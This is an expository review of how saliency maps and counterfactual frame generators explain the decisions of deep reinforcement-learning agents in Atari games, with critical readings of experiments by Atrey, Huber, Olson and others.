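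The background in many Atari games is close to black, so covering an object with a black patch works much like deleting it. Even then, the network may never have seen the game without that object. Noise looks even less like anything in the game, and the agent's training does not determine what it should do with a frame full of static or a half-covered ghost.

Agents can give strange Q-values to altered frames. A player can't lose points in Breakout, so the true future reward is never negative. Yet when Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests that started from noise, the average area under the Q-value curve was negative for every saliency method. They also found that agents sometimes gave a completely covered frame a higher value than the original.

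A saliency map reflects both how much the network uses the information in a region and how badly it reacts to the particular alteration made there. That reaction is a form of the fragility that attackers exploit. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) makes the similar criticism that altered frames are not guaranteed to be physically meaningful.

The insertion test has the same weakness, so it can't cleanly separate the two either. A map made with black patches did best when the test also used black, and maps made with grey or blurred alterations did better when the test used noise. A high area under the curve may therefore arise partly because the network reacts similarly to the alterations used for the map and those used in the test. Blurring didn't avoid this problem, although researchers had adopted it partly to avoid choosing a colour.

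### The case for perturbation maps

Huber and colleagues argue that each of these methods measures something narrower than what mattered most, not that the methods are useless. For example, SARFA with black patches in Ms Pacman shows which objects' presence mattered to the choice of action, while occlusion with black patches shows which mattered to the value estimate. Someone who first decides what to measure can choose the method and the fill to suit it.

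Greydanus and colleagues defend the local blur on similar grounds. Their score approximates the squared slope of the network's output in the direction from the sharp frame towards the blurred one. Moving in this direction always removes detail in one place, whereas an unrestricted gradient may point towards meaningless static. The argument is reasonable for a faint blur, but less so for one that almost erases a ball.

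If covering a ghost changes the Q-values, the network's calculation depends on those pixels, at least for that alteration. But it is a mistake to assume that this dependence explains how the agent acts on ordinary frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) therefore recommends using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses rather than to explain behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that perturbation maps do better than the alternatives. Chen's *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a measure called λ-alignment, which assesses whether a map indicates the action it is supposed to explain. Perturbation-based methods did significantly better on this measure than other kinds in experiments on Pacman and other Atari games. This too is only partial evidence of fidelity, because a map may indicate the right action for the wrong reason.

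The best evidence that saliency maps track what the network computes comes from averaging many maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds up the importance of the pixels in each object over a fixed set of 50 frames, and repeats this throughout training. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. In Breakout, agents trained with four different algorithms all shifted their attention to the ball and the paddle early on, before their game scores noticeably improved. Later, about 60% of attention went to the bricks in agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO.

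The colour tests matched these figures. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents lose almost all their reward at some stages of training, but had little effect on the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Three other mapping methods, including a perturbation-based one, also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. The comparison used the same frames for every agent, so the size and sharp edges of the bricks can't explain the difference between algorithms. This is good evidence that average maps can contain real information about what an agent relies on, but weaker evidence for the map of any single frame, because errors that cancel out over 50 frames may be large in one.

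### Masks that a second network learns

VisionMask, the method that Zuo and colleagues propose, trains a second network to draw the maps. For each action, this network produces a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and combines the frame s with a background image r:

s_m = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

Pixels with a high mask value stay visible and the others fade into the background. Training adjusts the masks so that the agent, whose weights stay fixed, still chooses its original action on the masked frame. It also pushes the agent's action probabilities towards being equal when the mask is reversed and only the supposedly irrelevant pixels are visible. A third loss term keeps the visible area small, since a mask that showed everything would trivially preserve the action.

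Zuo and colleagues tested it on PPO agents for Enduro, Seaquest and Ms Pacman, along with three other environments. The table gives their results for Ms Pacman. "Explainer" is an earlier learned method, originally for image classifiers. Sparseness is high when a map concentrates its scores on few pixels. The last column shows how much a map changes relative to a small change in the frame, so lower values mean steadier maps.

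| Method | Same action on masked frame | Insertion score | Sparseness | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 84.5% | 37.7% | 96.6% | 9.1% |
| RISE | 92.6% | 45.7% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Blur method | 46.1% | 14.2% | 57.4% | 0.17% |
| SARFA | 42.4% | 15.6% | 66.5% | 0.13% |
| Explainer | 97.6% | 59.2% | 81.2% | 0.22% |
| VisionMask | 98.7% | 62.8% | 89.5% | 0.20% |

The first column favours VisionMask because its training directly rewards keeping the same action. Blur and SARFA maps rank regions and weren't designed to be multiplied by a frame. RISE does well in that column because its maps are almost flat, so the masked frame still contains nearly everything. On a deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first, SARFA scored 18.8%, close to VisionMask's 17.0% (lower is better).

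The choice of fill still matters for learned masks. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5% with the background as the fill, 56.9% with a blurred fill, and 51.7% with black.

Learned masks also add a difficulty, because training them resembles training an attack. For their attack, Tretschk and colleagues also trained a second network to alter a frozen agent's input. VisionMask's network is much more limited because it can only fade pixels into a background, but it also learns by trial and error which changes make one particular agent choose an action. A mask that preserves the action therefore shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce it on the altered frame, but the agent may rely on other pixels when it sees the whole screen.

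In a survey of 63 people, more than 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful for understanding the agents. The survey measures how convincing the maps are, and people could also find a misleading map helpful.

### Maps of attacked frames

Since faint perturbations can change an agent's action, they might also change its saliency map. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, examined this in Reacher Easy, a simulated task in which an arm has to touch a target. They used four agents based on Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined futures. They applied five kinds of repeated-gradient attack to one frame, changing no value by more than 0.06. For each version of the frame, they covered small patches and measured how much the agent's intended movement changed.

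The attacked frames looked almost the same as the originals, but their saliency maps looked different. The share of saliency on the target fell by between 24% and 40% across the four agents.

| Agent | Share on target, clean frame | Share on target, average over attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Dreamer | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% | 2.8% |

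The shares are small partly because the target covers little of the image. Other measures were less consistent. The centre of the map moved away from the target for two agents and towards it for the other two. We cannot tell from one frame how typical these results are, and the study uses the maps only as supplementary evidence.

Attacks target the network's internal calculation, including its action choices and value estimates, so a faithful saliency map should change when they succeed. A map that shifts under attack therefore isn't necessarily wrong. The shift would count against the mapping method if the agent's outputs on the frame stayed almost the same, because the map would then depend on details that make no difference to the decision. Telling these cases apart requires reporting the change in the outputs alongside the change in the map, preferably over many frames.

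A brief literature search found no equivalent test on an Atari agent, though one may exist. The closest Atari evidence is the last column of the Ms Pacman table, for which Zuo and colleagues made small changes to frames without trying to fool the agent. LIME's maps changed far more than any others, and RISE's hardly changed. But RISE's maps were also nearly flat, and the test favored RISE because the small changes were of the same type that RISE itself uses. A map's steadiness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the map singles out parts of the frame and whether the agent's decision changed.

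## Do explanations read off the maps survive experiments on the game?

A saliency map can correctly show which pixels matter and still lead people to a wrong explanation. If blurring the gap in a Breakout wall changes an agent's outputs, the network depends on those pixels. "The agent has learned to aim at tunnels" is a much stronger claim, because it also predicts what the agent would do with a gap somewhere else. Atrey and colleagues tested explanations of this kind by changing the game and checking whether the saliency changed as the explanation predicted.

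### Forty explanations, three experiments

The study began with a survey of how researchers used the maps. Among 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency method, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

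Some of the claims are hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and another is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly met its target. It isn't clear what experiment could disprove either claim. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims that names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should result.

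Experiments supported all three claims that researchers tested. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent always shot from the left, which suited the usual formation of aliens. When they inverted the formation, it still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen, and found that it mostly died of suffocation. These three results are weak evidence for the untested claims, however, because researchers are less likely to publish an explanation that their own experiment has contradicted.

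The survey also describes early practice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024, so the proportion of tested claims may have changed since.

### What should the experiment change?

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
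|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new place |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter.

Adversarial perturbations and most saliency methods distort the image without changing the state of the game. To test a claim about tunnels or enemies, an experimenter should instead change the game's state and have the game render the new image.

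The classification does not fully cover changes that leave the game as it was but alter what the picture appears to show. The few-pixel attack that drew a fake second ball in Pong made such a change, and blurring a one-pixel ball until it disappears has a similar effect. Atrey and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that saliency methods that mask whole objects may not be pure distortions.

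The category of an intervention can also depend on the claim being tested. Mirroring only the bricks in Breakout preserves the tunnel, so it is a suitable test of the claim that the agent recognises tunnels. If the claim is that the agent responds to a tunnel near the ball, the same change is a fat-hand intervention, because it also alters the distance between the tunnel and the ball.

Editing the original games is awkward because their source code isn't public. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (*ToyBox*, 2018) therefore rewrote Breakout so that an experimenter can pause the game, edit its state and resume play. A later version added Amidar and Space Invaders. The copies aren't exact, but Tosch, Clary and colleagues (*Toybox*, 2019) found that agents trained with three algorithms reached roughly similar scores in the original and rewritten games.

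Atrey and colleagues used this software for three case studies, with one A2C agent for Breakout and one for Amidar. They made three kinds of map for each altered state. One used gradients, one used the local blur that Greydanus and colleagues introduced, and one came from covering whole objects with the background colour.

### The Breakout tunnel

A tunnel in Breakout is a hole through the wall of bricks. Once the ball gets through, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and removes many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues reported that their agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The site of the tunnel lights up on the saliency map and stays bright until the tunnel is finished.

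Atrey and colleagues tested the explanation that the agent has learned to recognise a partly built tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If that were true, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as bright on the saliency map. They took a frame with a bright tunnel and shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel's saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the paddle and the ball to the far left, but the saliency still depended on where the tunnel was. The saliency didn't carry over to the mirrored tunnel when they mirrored the wall alone or the wall, ball and paddle together.

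This is good evidence that the agent had no general response to tunnels. It doesn't show that the original map was wrong, because the agent may have learned a rule about one place on the screen. Such a rule is easy to learn because the layer after the filters has separate weights for each position. If an agent always digs in the same column, it rarely sees a tunnel anywhere else, so training does little to shape its response to one there.

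Tests of behaviour support this interpretation. Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel. They made such a board for every brick in the wall and gave two PPO agents 30 attempts at each. An agent that exploits tunnels in general should hit the last brick quickly wherever it is. Instead, the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, and each agent tended to send the ball to the same place whatever the board looked like. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send it to the right side, and the one trained for 50 million to the centre column.

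The second agent played well, averaging 777 out of a possible 864 points. It handled most starting angles of the ball well, including some it may never have seen in training. Its skill at returning the ball therefore carried over to new situations much better than its aim did. *Graying the black box* (2016) had earlier described a DQN agent that dug its tunnel on the left of the screen. Each of these agents seems to have preferred a different place to tunnel.

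Atrey and colleagues measured how the saliency changed when the tunnel moved, but not where the agent then sent the ball. Foley and colleagues recorded which bricks the ball hit but made no saliency maps. Taking both measurements on the same agent would show whether a tunnel's brightness on the map predicts how hard the agent tries to reach it.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. This may be because the agent uses the score to guide its route. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its moves sees the same scores at the same moments, and each score could cue the next move.

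Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. The table shows how strongly differences in reward between the altered and normal games correlated with differences in saliency on the displayed score.

| Change to the score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
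| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes damaged play to some degree, usually because the agent died early, yet the saliency on the score stayed close to its normal course. Even the correlation of 0.274 for object masking accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. Someone who saw only the maps could hardly have told that the agent was playing badly.

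The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but its full results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are too low, because the test treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent. The analysis also counted saliency as zero after an early death, while the reward stayed at its last value, so early deaths could produce a positive correlation on their own. These problems don't affect the main result, that the correlations are small.

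The result only partly undermines the maps. They correctly marked the score as something the network depended on, since changing it hurt the agent's play. But they didn't show how the agent used the score. Covering the digits can change the network's outputs by the same amount whether the score is 40 or 3,000, even if the agent chooses a different move in each case.

The experiment doesn't establish how the agent used the score either. Random scores would disrupt an agent that looks up its next move by the score. They might also disrupt an agent that never learned such a rule but reacts badly to unfamiliar pictures, such as one showing a score of 3,000 at the start of a game. A more specific test would display a score from an earlier moment in the same game. An agent that looks up its moves by the score should then repeat the move it made at that moment.

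### Enemies in Amidar

The third explanation came from watching the maps during play. Enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them.

Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again. If being closer makes an enemy more salient, the correlations between distance and saliency should be clearly negative.

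| Enemy | Object masking, normal play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.03, because the stated p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03 better. With that correction, object masking gives a clear negative correlation for only one of five enemies in normal play, and that correlation disappears when the experimenters move the enemy.

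Atrey and colleagues say they found no correlation for blur maps, but in normal play all five enemies were somewhat brighter on these maps when they were closer. The pattern that people noticed was therefore real for blur maps, though weak. It mostly vanished when the experimenters set the distance themselves, which suggests that distance did not cause it. Enemies may, for example, tend to be close when the agent's outputs are sensitive for some other reason, and only an intervention could distinguish that from an effect of distance.

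Amidar's enemies also make the test hard to interpret. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that each enemy follows a fixed loop, probably stored as a list of positions. If an experimenter moves an enemy, the enemy jumps back to its loop at the next step, so it poses no lasting threat. An agent trained against such enemies can learn when each passage is safe, so it doesn't need to judge distance. If the agent learned this timing instead, maps that don't reflect distance would be correct.

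The explanation also predicted that the agent would avoid enemies, but the test did not measure that. The rewritten game allows a better experiment because its enemies can be made to turn at random or chase the player on sight instead of moving in fixed loops. An experimenter could then count how often the agent turns away from an enemy in its path and check whether it does so more often when the enemy is bright on the map.

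### What "exploratory" still allows

These results support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps should be used to form hypotheses about an agent's behavior, not to explain it. A hypothesis that comes from a map still needs to be tested by experiment.

The case studies can't show how often such hypotheses are false. They cover three explanations and only two agents, both trained with the same algorithm. The researchers chose the explanations because the behaviour was unusual, interesting or much discussed. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary and say they wanted to demonstrate a method.

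Their test also relies on the debatable assumption that an agent with a general concept of a tunnel should produce nearly the same saliency wherever the tunnel is. Saliency depends on how much the agent's outputs change, and they could change by different amounts in two places even if the agent aimed equally well at both. Moving the tunnel creates a legal state of the game, but the agent may never reach that state through its own play, so the picture may still be unfamiliar to it.

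Huber and colleagues object that the work relies on people inspecting maps by eye to both form and check the hypotheses. This is a reasonable criticism of the Breakout study, whose conclusion rests largely on comparing saliency patterns. It applies less to the Amidar studies, which averaged saliency inside fixed boxes and calculated correlations.

Maps have been useful for exploration, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using them. Rosynski and colleagues had an A3C agent that failed to learn, and its map was blank because no gradient reached the input from the output. They computed maps from each layer and found that the first three layers were learning but the bidirectional layers after them weren't. When they replaced the bidirectional layers with an ordinary memory layer, the agent began to learn at once, which confirmed that those layers were at fault.

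More recent studies rely more on experiments on the game. Delfosse and colleagues argue that importance maps can show which parts of the screen are decisive but not the reasoning behind a move. Maps for their Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as maps for a sensible player might, and only changing the opponent's behaviour revealed the shortcut. They have since collected more than 224 changes to 33 games. However, most of their tests measure the loss of score without first making a prediction from a map, so they are better evidence that agents rely on the wrong things than of how often maps mislead.

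*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the most direct reply, because it accepts the criticism and tries to meet it. It states that attention profiles alone can't establish whether an agent uses a feature, and it pairs them with tests of behaviour. Besides the brick-colour test in Breakout, it includes an experiment with three purpose-built versions of Pong:

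- The basic version has one ball and the usual rewards.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that earns nothing.
- The dual version rewards the agent for hitting the second ball with its paddle, as well as for scoring with the first.

The study trained 50 A2C agents on each version and added up the saliency on each object. For agents trained on the distractor version, saliency was highest on the first ball, with some on the second, whereas agents trained on the dual version had more on the second. The study then tested 20 agents from each version in 100 trials where they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

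This prediction from saliency survived an experiment with far more agents than the 2020 case studies used. Part of the result is unsurprising, since anyone who knew the rewards could have guessed which ball the agents would prefer. The distractor agents are more informative because they sometimes went for the worthless ball, in line with the attention they still gave it. One limit that matters for Amidar is that the method adds up saliency over objects a person has labelled in advance, which can hide relations such as distance and speed.

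### A console whose workings are known

Experiments on the game can refute an explanation, but they can't confirm it against the agent's true reasons, which remain unknown. Maier and colleagues propose first testing explanation methods on a complex system that people fully understand, and they chose the Atari console itself. Their inspiration was a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor of the same family as the Atari's. The methods found structure that looked meaningful, but they didn't reveal how the chip works.

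Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console in two programming languages. Both versions run the original game programs, and on all 64 games tested they matched a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel of every frame. Atrey and colleagues used rewritten games, which were not exact copies of the originals.

They also made the console differentiable, so that gradient-based explanation methods can run on it. An ordinary console works in discrete steps. A program either jumps to another instruction or doesn't, and a tiny change to the input usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. The rebuilt console gives each such decision a smooth counterpart and combines the two:

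value = soft + stop(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the console's exact result, "soft" is the smooth approximation, and "stop" means the gradient calculation treats the bracket as a constant. If the console jumps, the hard value is 1. With a soft value of 0.8, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the game runs as it should. The gradient comes only from the smooth part, which makes it a useful substitute for a gradient that the real console doesn't have.

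A demonstration in Space Invaders shows why it helps to know the mechanism. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index, and the plain gradient through that index is zero everywhere. A map based on that gradient would show the joystick having no effect. When Maier and colleagues replaced the index with a smooth function of position, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from the cannon's movement back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and zero for up and down.

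The console's wiring is known, so the blank map is certainly wrong and the other one is right. But the demonstration is a weak test of explanation methods in general, because the researchers knew where the gradient vanished and designed the repair for that spot. They present the demonstration as a proof of concept and don't rank any methods.

The known mechanism is how the joystick and the game program produce the picture, and the gradients explain that rather than how a trained agent chooses its move. A method that explains the console correctly could still fail on an agent's network.

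In principle, the console could help connect pixels with the game objects people use in their explanations. Multiplying the console's gradient by an agent's would estimate how a byte of memory, such as the one that holds the ball's height, affects a Q-value. Maier and colleagues leave learned agents for future work, and half of the calculation would still go through the agent's network. For trained agents, the closest thing to a known answer is still a planted cue, such as the hint pixels.

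## When does a changed frame explain a decision?

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter, but it doesn't show how they would have to change for the agent to act differently. A counterfactual explanation shows this with a slightly altered frame on which the agent would choose another action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms Pacman in which an agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill in the top right corner. The agent might be avoiding a ghost, or it might never have learned the route. In the altered frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

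An attacker also looks for a slightly altered frame on which the agent acts differently, so the two searches can be identical.

### A moved ball or scattered pixels

Let s be the observation, π(s) the action the agent chooses on it, and a′ some other action. The search is to

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where d is a measure of distance. In practice, researchers often replace the condition with a penalty, as Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes:

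minimise d(s, s′) + λ d′(f(s′), y)

Here f(s′) is the network's output on the altered frame, y is the desired output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the ball in Pong is one white pixel on a black background, and each of the following edits, applied to all four frames of the stack, changes the agent's action from down to up.

| Edit | Values changed | Total change (ℓ1) | ℓ2 | Largest change (ℓ∞) |
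|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moved elsewhere | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Stray white dot in the background | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Every value changed by 0.001 | 28,224 | 28.2 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

The moved ball is a smaller edit than the faint pattern on some distance measures and a larger one on others. But the stray dot is at least as small an edit as the moved ball on every measure, so changing the measure isn't enough to make the search rank the moved ball ahead of the dot.

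Also requiring s′ to be a stack of frames that the game could produce solves this. This rules out the dot and the faint pattern but allows the moved ball, as long as its four positions form a possible path. The result then means that the agent would have gone up if the ball had been there, which a player can judge.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing method that edits pixels directly, without this condition. The frames it produced were either identical to the originals or covered in snow-like specks. Freiesleben's explanation is that realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, so the nearest input with a different output is probably unlike anything the network was trained on.

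Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in principle. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) considers them formally equivalent and says they differ in what the changed features mean to people. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which common methods for the two are equivalent, and gives an upper bound on how far apart their solutions can be. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual needn't. A classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but one could still ask how a handwritten 3 would have to change for the classifier to label it a 9.

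Freiesleben's distinction is harder to apply to a game, because an action can be right for the frame the agent sees but wrong for the actual state of the game, as in the SHIFT attack. The same realistic frame could explain the policy to a person and make the agent lose a point if it received that frame during play.

### Redrawing the frame from a compressed representation

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Olson and colleagues with the first method for producing counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents. They had published an early version as *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019).

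Their method starts with a trained A3C agent. The agent's last hidden layer summarises the observation in 256 numbers, z, from which the network computes the action probabilities. The agent plays 25 million steps with some random actions, and the recorded frames are used to train four parts:

- An encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers.
- A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those 16 numbers. The encoder learns to make this as hard as possible, so it discards details that indicate the action.
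- A generator redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to fill in what the encoder discarded.
- A second autoencoder compresses z into 128 numbers, w, in such a way that small moves should still correspond to realistic activity in the agent.

To explain a decision, the method starts from the agent's own point w₀ and searches for a nearby w that minimises

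‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

The first term keeps w close to w₀, with distance measured inside the agent rather than in pixels. The second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. The generator then produces a frame from the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

Olson and colleagues show examples from Q\*bert, Seaquest, Crazy Climber and Space Invaders. In one Q\*bert frame, the agent would have jumped up and to the left if it had already visited the square up and to the right. One generated Seaquest frame contained two submarines, although the training frames never contained more than one. Small objects such as shots also sometimes disappear, which they warn could matter in Pong.

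In the first test, thirty people rated how real Space Invaders images looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the method's frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version 1.93. The difference between real frames and the method's frames was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result is little evidence that they look equally real.

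In a second study, 60 people had to pick out a flawed Space Invaders agent. Olson and colleagues had kept this agent from seeing the part of the screen with the player's ship, but it scored about as well as a normal one. Participants watched both agents play, then looked at ten explanations for each. Half saw generated frames, and the other half saw real frames chosen from 25 million. To choose each real frame, the researchers looked at those on which the agent had acted differently and took the one with the most similar internal activity.

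| | Generated frames | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent, before explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Found the flawed agent, after explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw, after explanations | 60% | 17% |

People would have named the flaw 12.5% of the time by guessing. The real frames were plausible, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. A plausible frame therefore also needs to be close to the original to explain a decision.

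However, the task suited the method. The generated frames never moved the flawed agent's ship, so participants only had to notice which object stayed still. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its frames easier to see.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It sorts frames into categories by the action the agent takes, such as going left or right, and trains a generator to convert frames from one category to another. Tobias Huber, who also led the earlier benchmark of saliency maps, developed it with colleagues from StarGAN, an existing translation network.

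They sampled 400,000 frames per agent and labelled each with the agent's action. For the Ms Pacman agents, they also removed duplicates and balanced the actions. The generator G takes a frame and a target action, and trains on three goals:

1. A discriminator should take the new frame for a real one.
2. The same discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, should predict a′.
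3. Translating the frame back should restore the original, which means keeping ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ small.

The third goal discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action. The method needs no access to the agent's weights.

Huber and colleagues tested three Ms Pacman agents with different rewards, along with the normal and flawed Space Invaders agents from the earlier study. Validity is the share of altered frames on which the agent chooses the target action.

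| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues' method | Values unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Values unchanged, Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, standard reward | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Ms Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Ms Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
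| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

The Ms Pacman agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so an agent choosing at random would match the target about 20% and 17% of the time. The older method does only slightly better, partly because its training doesn't include a check that the agent would take the target action on the finished picture. Yet pictures from this method had helped 90% of participants find the flawed agent, so an explanation can be useful for one task even if most of its "what if" claims are false.

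The validity figures also have a weakness. Both methods generate only one frame, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times to fill the stack. The four identical frames show no motion, and this alone could change the agent's action.

Saulières reproduces one of the study's Ms Pacman examples, in which the agent moves right and the altered frame should make it move left. The older method's frame leaves out Ms Pacman, so a viewer can't learn much from being told that the agent would go left. GANterfactual-RL's frame shows the character, partly visible, on the left side of the maze. This is a single example, but it shows that a generator can leave out the most important object on the screen.

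In the user study, people looked at five frames for each Ms Pacman agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. Out of three possible points, they averaged 0.80 without explanations, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The explanations didn't help them choose which agent to use for a high score or for long survival. People who saw no altered frames were significantly more satisfied than those who saw frames altered by the older method, and GANterfactual-RL didn't raise satisfaction either. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

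The gain in understanding may be somewhat inflated. Each group began with 30 people, but Huber and colleagues excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered frames, which could apply only to people who were given them. The remaining 23 may have been more careful than average.

### Which change made the difference?

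*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames of the stack and uses a saliency map to discourage changes outside the salient regions. In its Pong example, a DQN agent moves down on the original input but up when the method puts the ball closer to the agent's paddle. On the same frame, Olson and colleagues' method draws two paddles, fades the ball and changes the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Even if that frame changed the action, nobody could tell which alteration was responsible.

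The table gives their results for DQN agents.

| Method | Validity, Pong | Validity, Space Invaders | Validity, Ms Pacman | Pixels changed, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 92% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 66% | 30% | 37% | 57% |
| SAFE-RL | 94% | 46% | 42% | 56% |

The two scores of 100% are misleading. Samadi and colleagues found that the generator had overfitted and was repeating scenes. A generator that always produces one image for "left" and another for "right" can score perfectly without explaining anything about the frame in question.

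The last column shows that SAFE-RL changed more than half of the pixels in Pong, although moving a ball takes only a few. Most of these changes must be faint, or the picture would look wrong, and an FGSM attack also uses faint changes across the whole screen. The viewer sees that the ball has moved and attributes the new action to that, but the cause could be a pattern too faint to notice.

This risk is probably greater for SAFE-RL than for GANterfactual-RL. SAFE-RL trains its generator directly on the agent's response, with the loss −log π(a′ | s′), so its training resembles an attack's, as does VisionMask's. The discriminator and the saliency map limit the generator but don't rule out faint patterns. GANterfactual-RL's generator is trained on the response of a separate network instead, so it has less opportunity to exploit quirks of one particular agent.

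Good explanations and adversarial examples can both have high validity. Olson and colleagues similarly reject the probability of the target action as a measure of quality, because adversarial examples also score highly on it. One could check directly by pasting the moved ball and the faint changes into separate copies of the original frames and seeing which copy leads to a different action.

### What a realistic picture can hide

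Requiring realistic frames can also make an agent look more sensible than it is. If a single stray pixel can change the agent's action, a generator trained on normal play is unlikely to draw that pixel and will show a moved ball or a missing ghost instead. Similarly, if the original frame had been attacked, the generator might redraw it without the perturbation, which would leave the real cause of the action out of the explanation.

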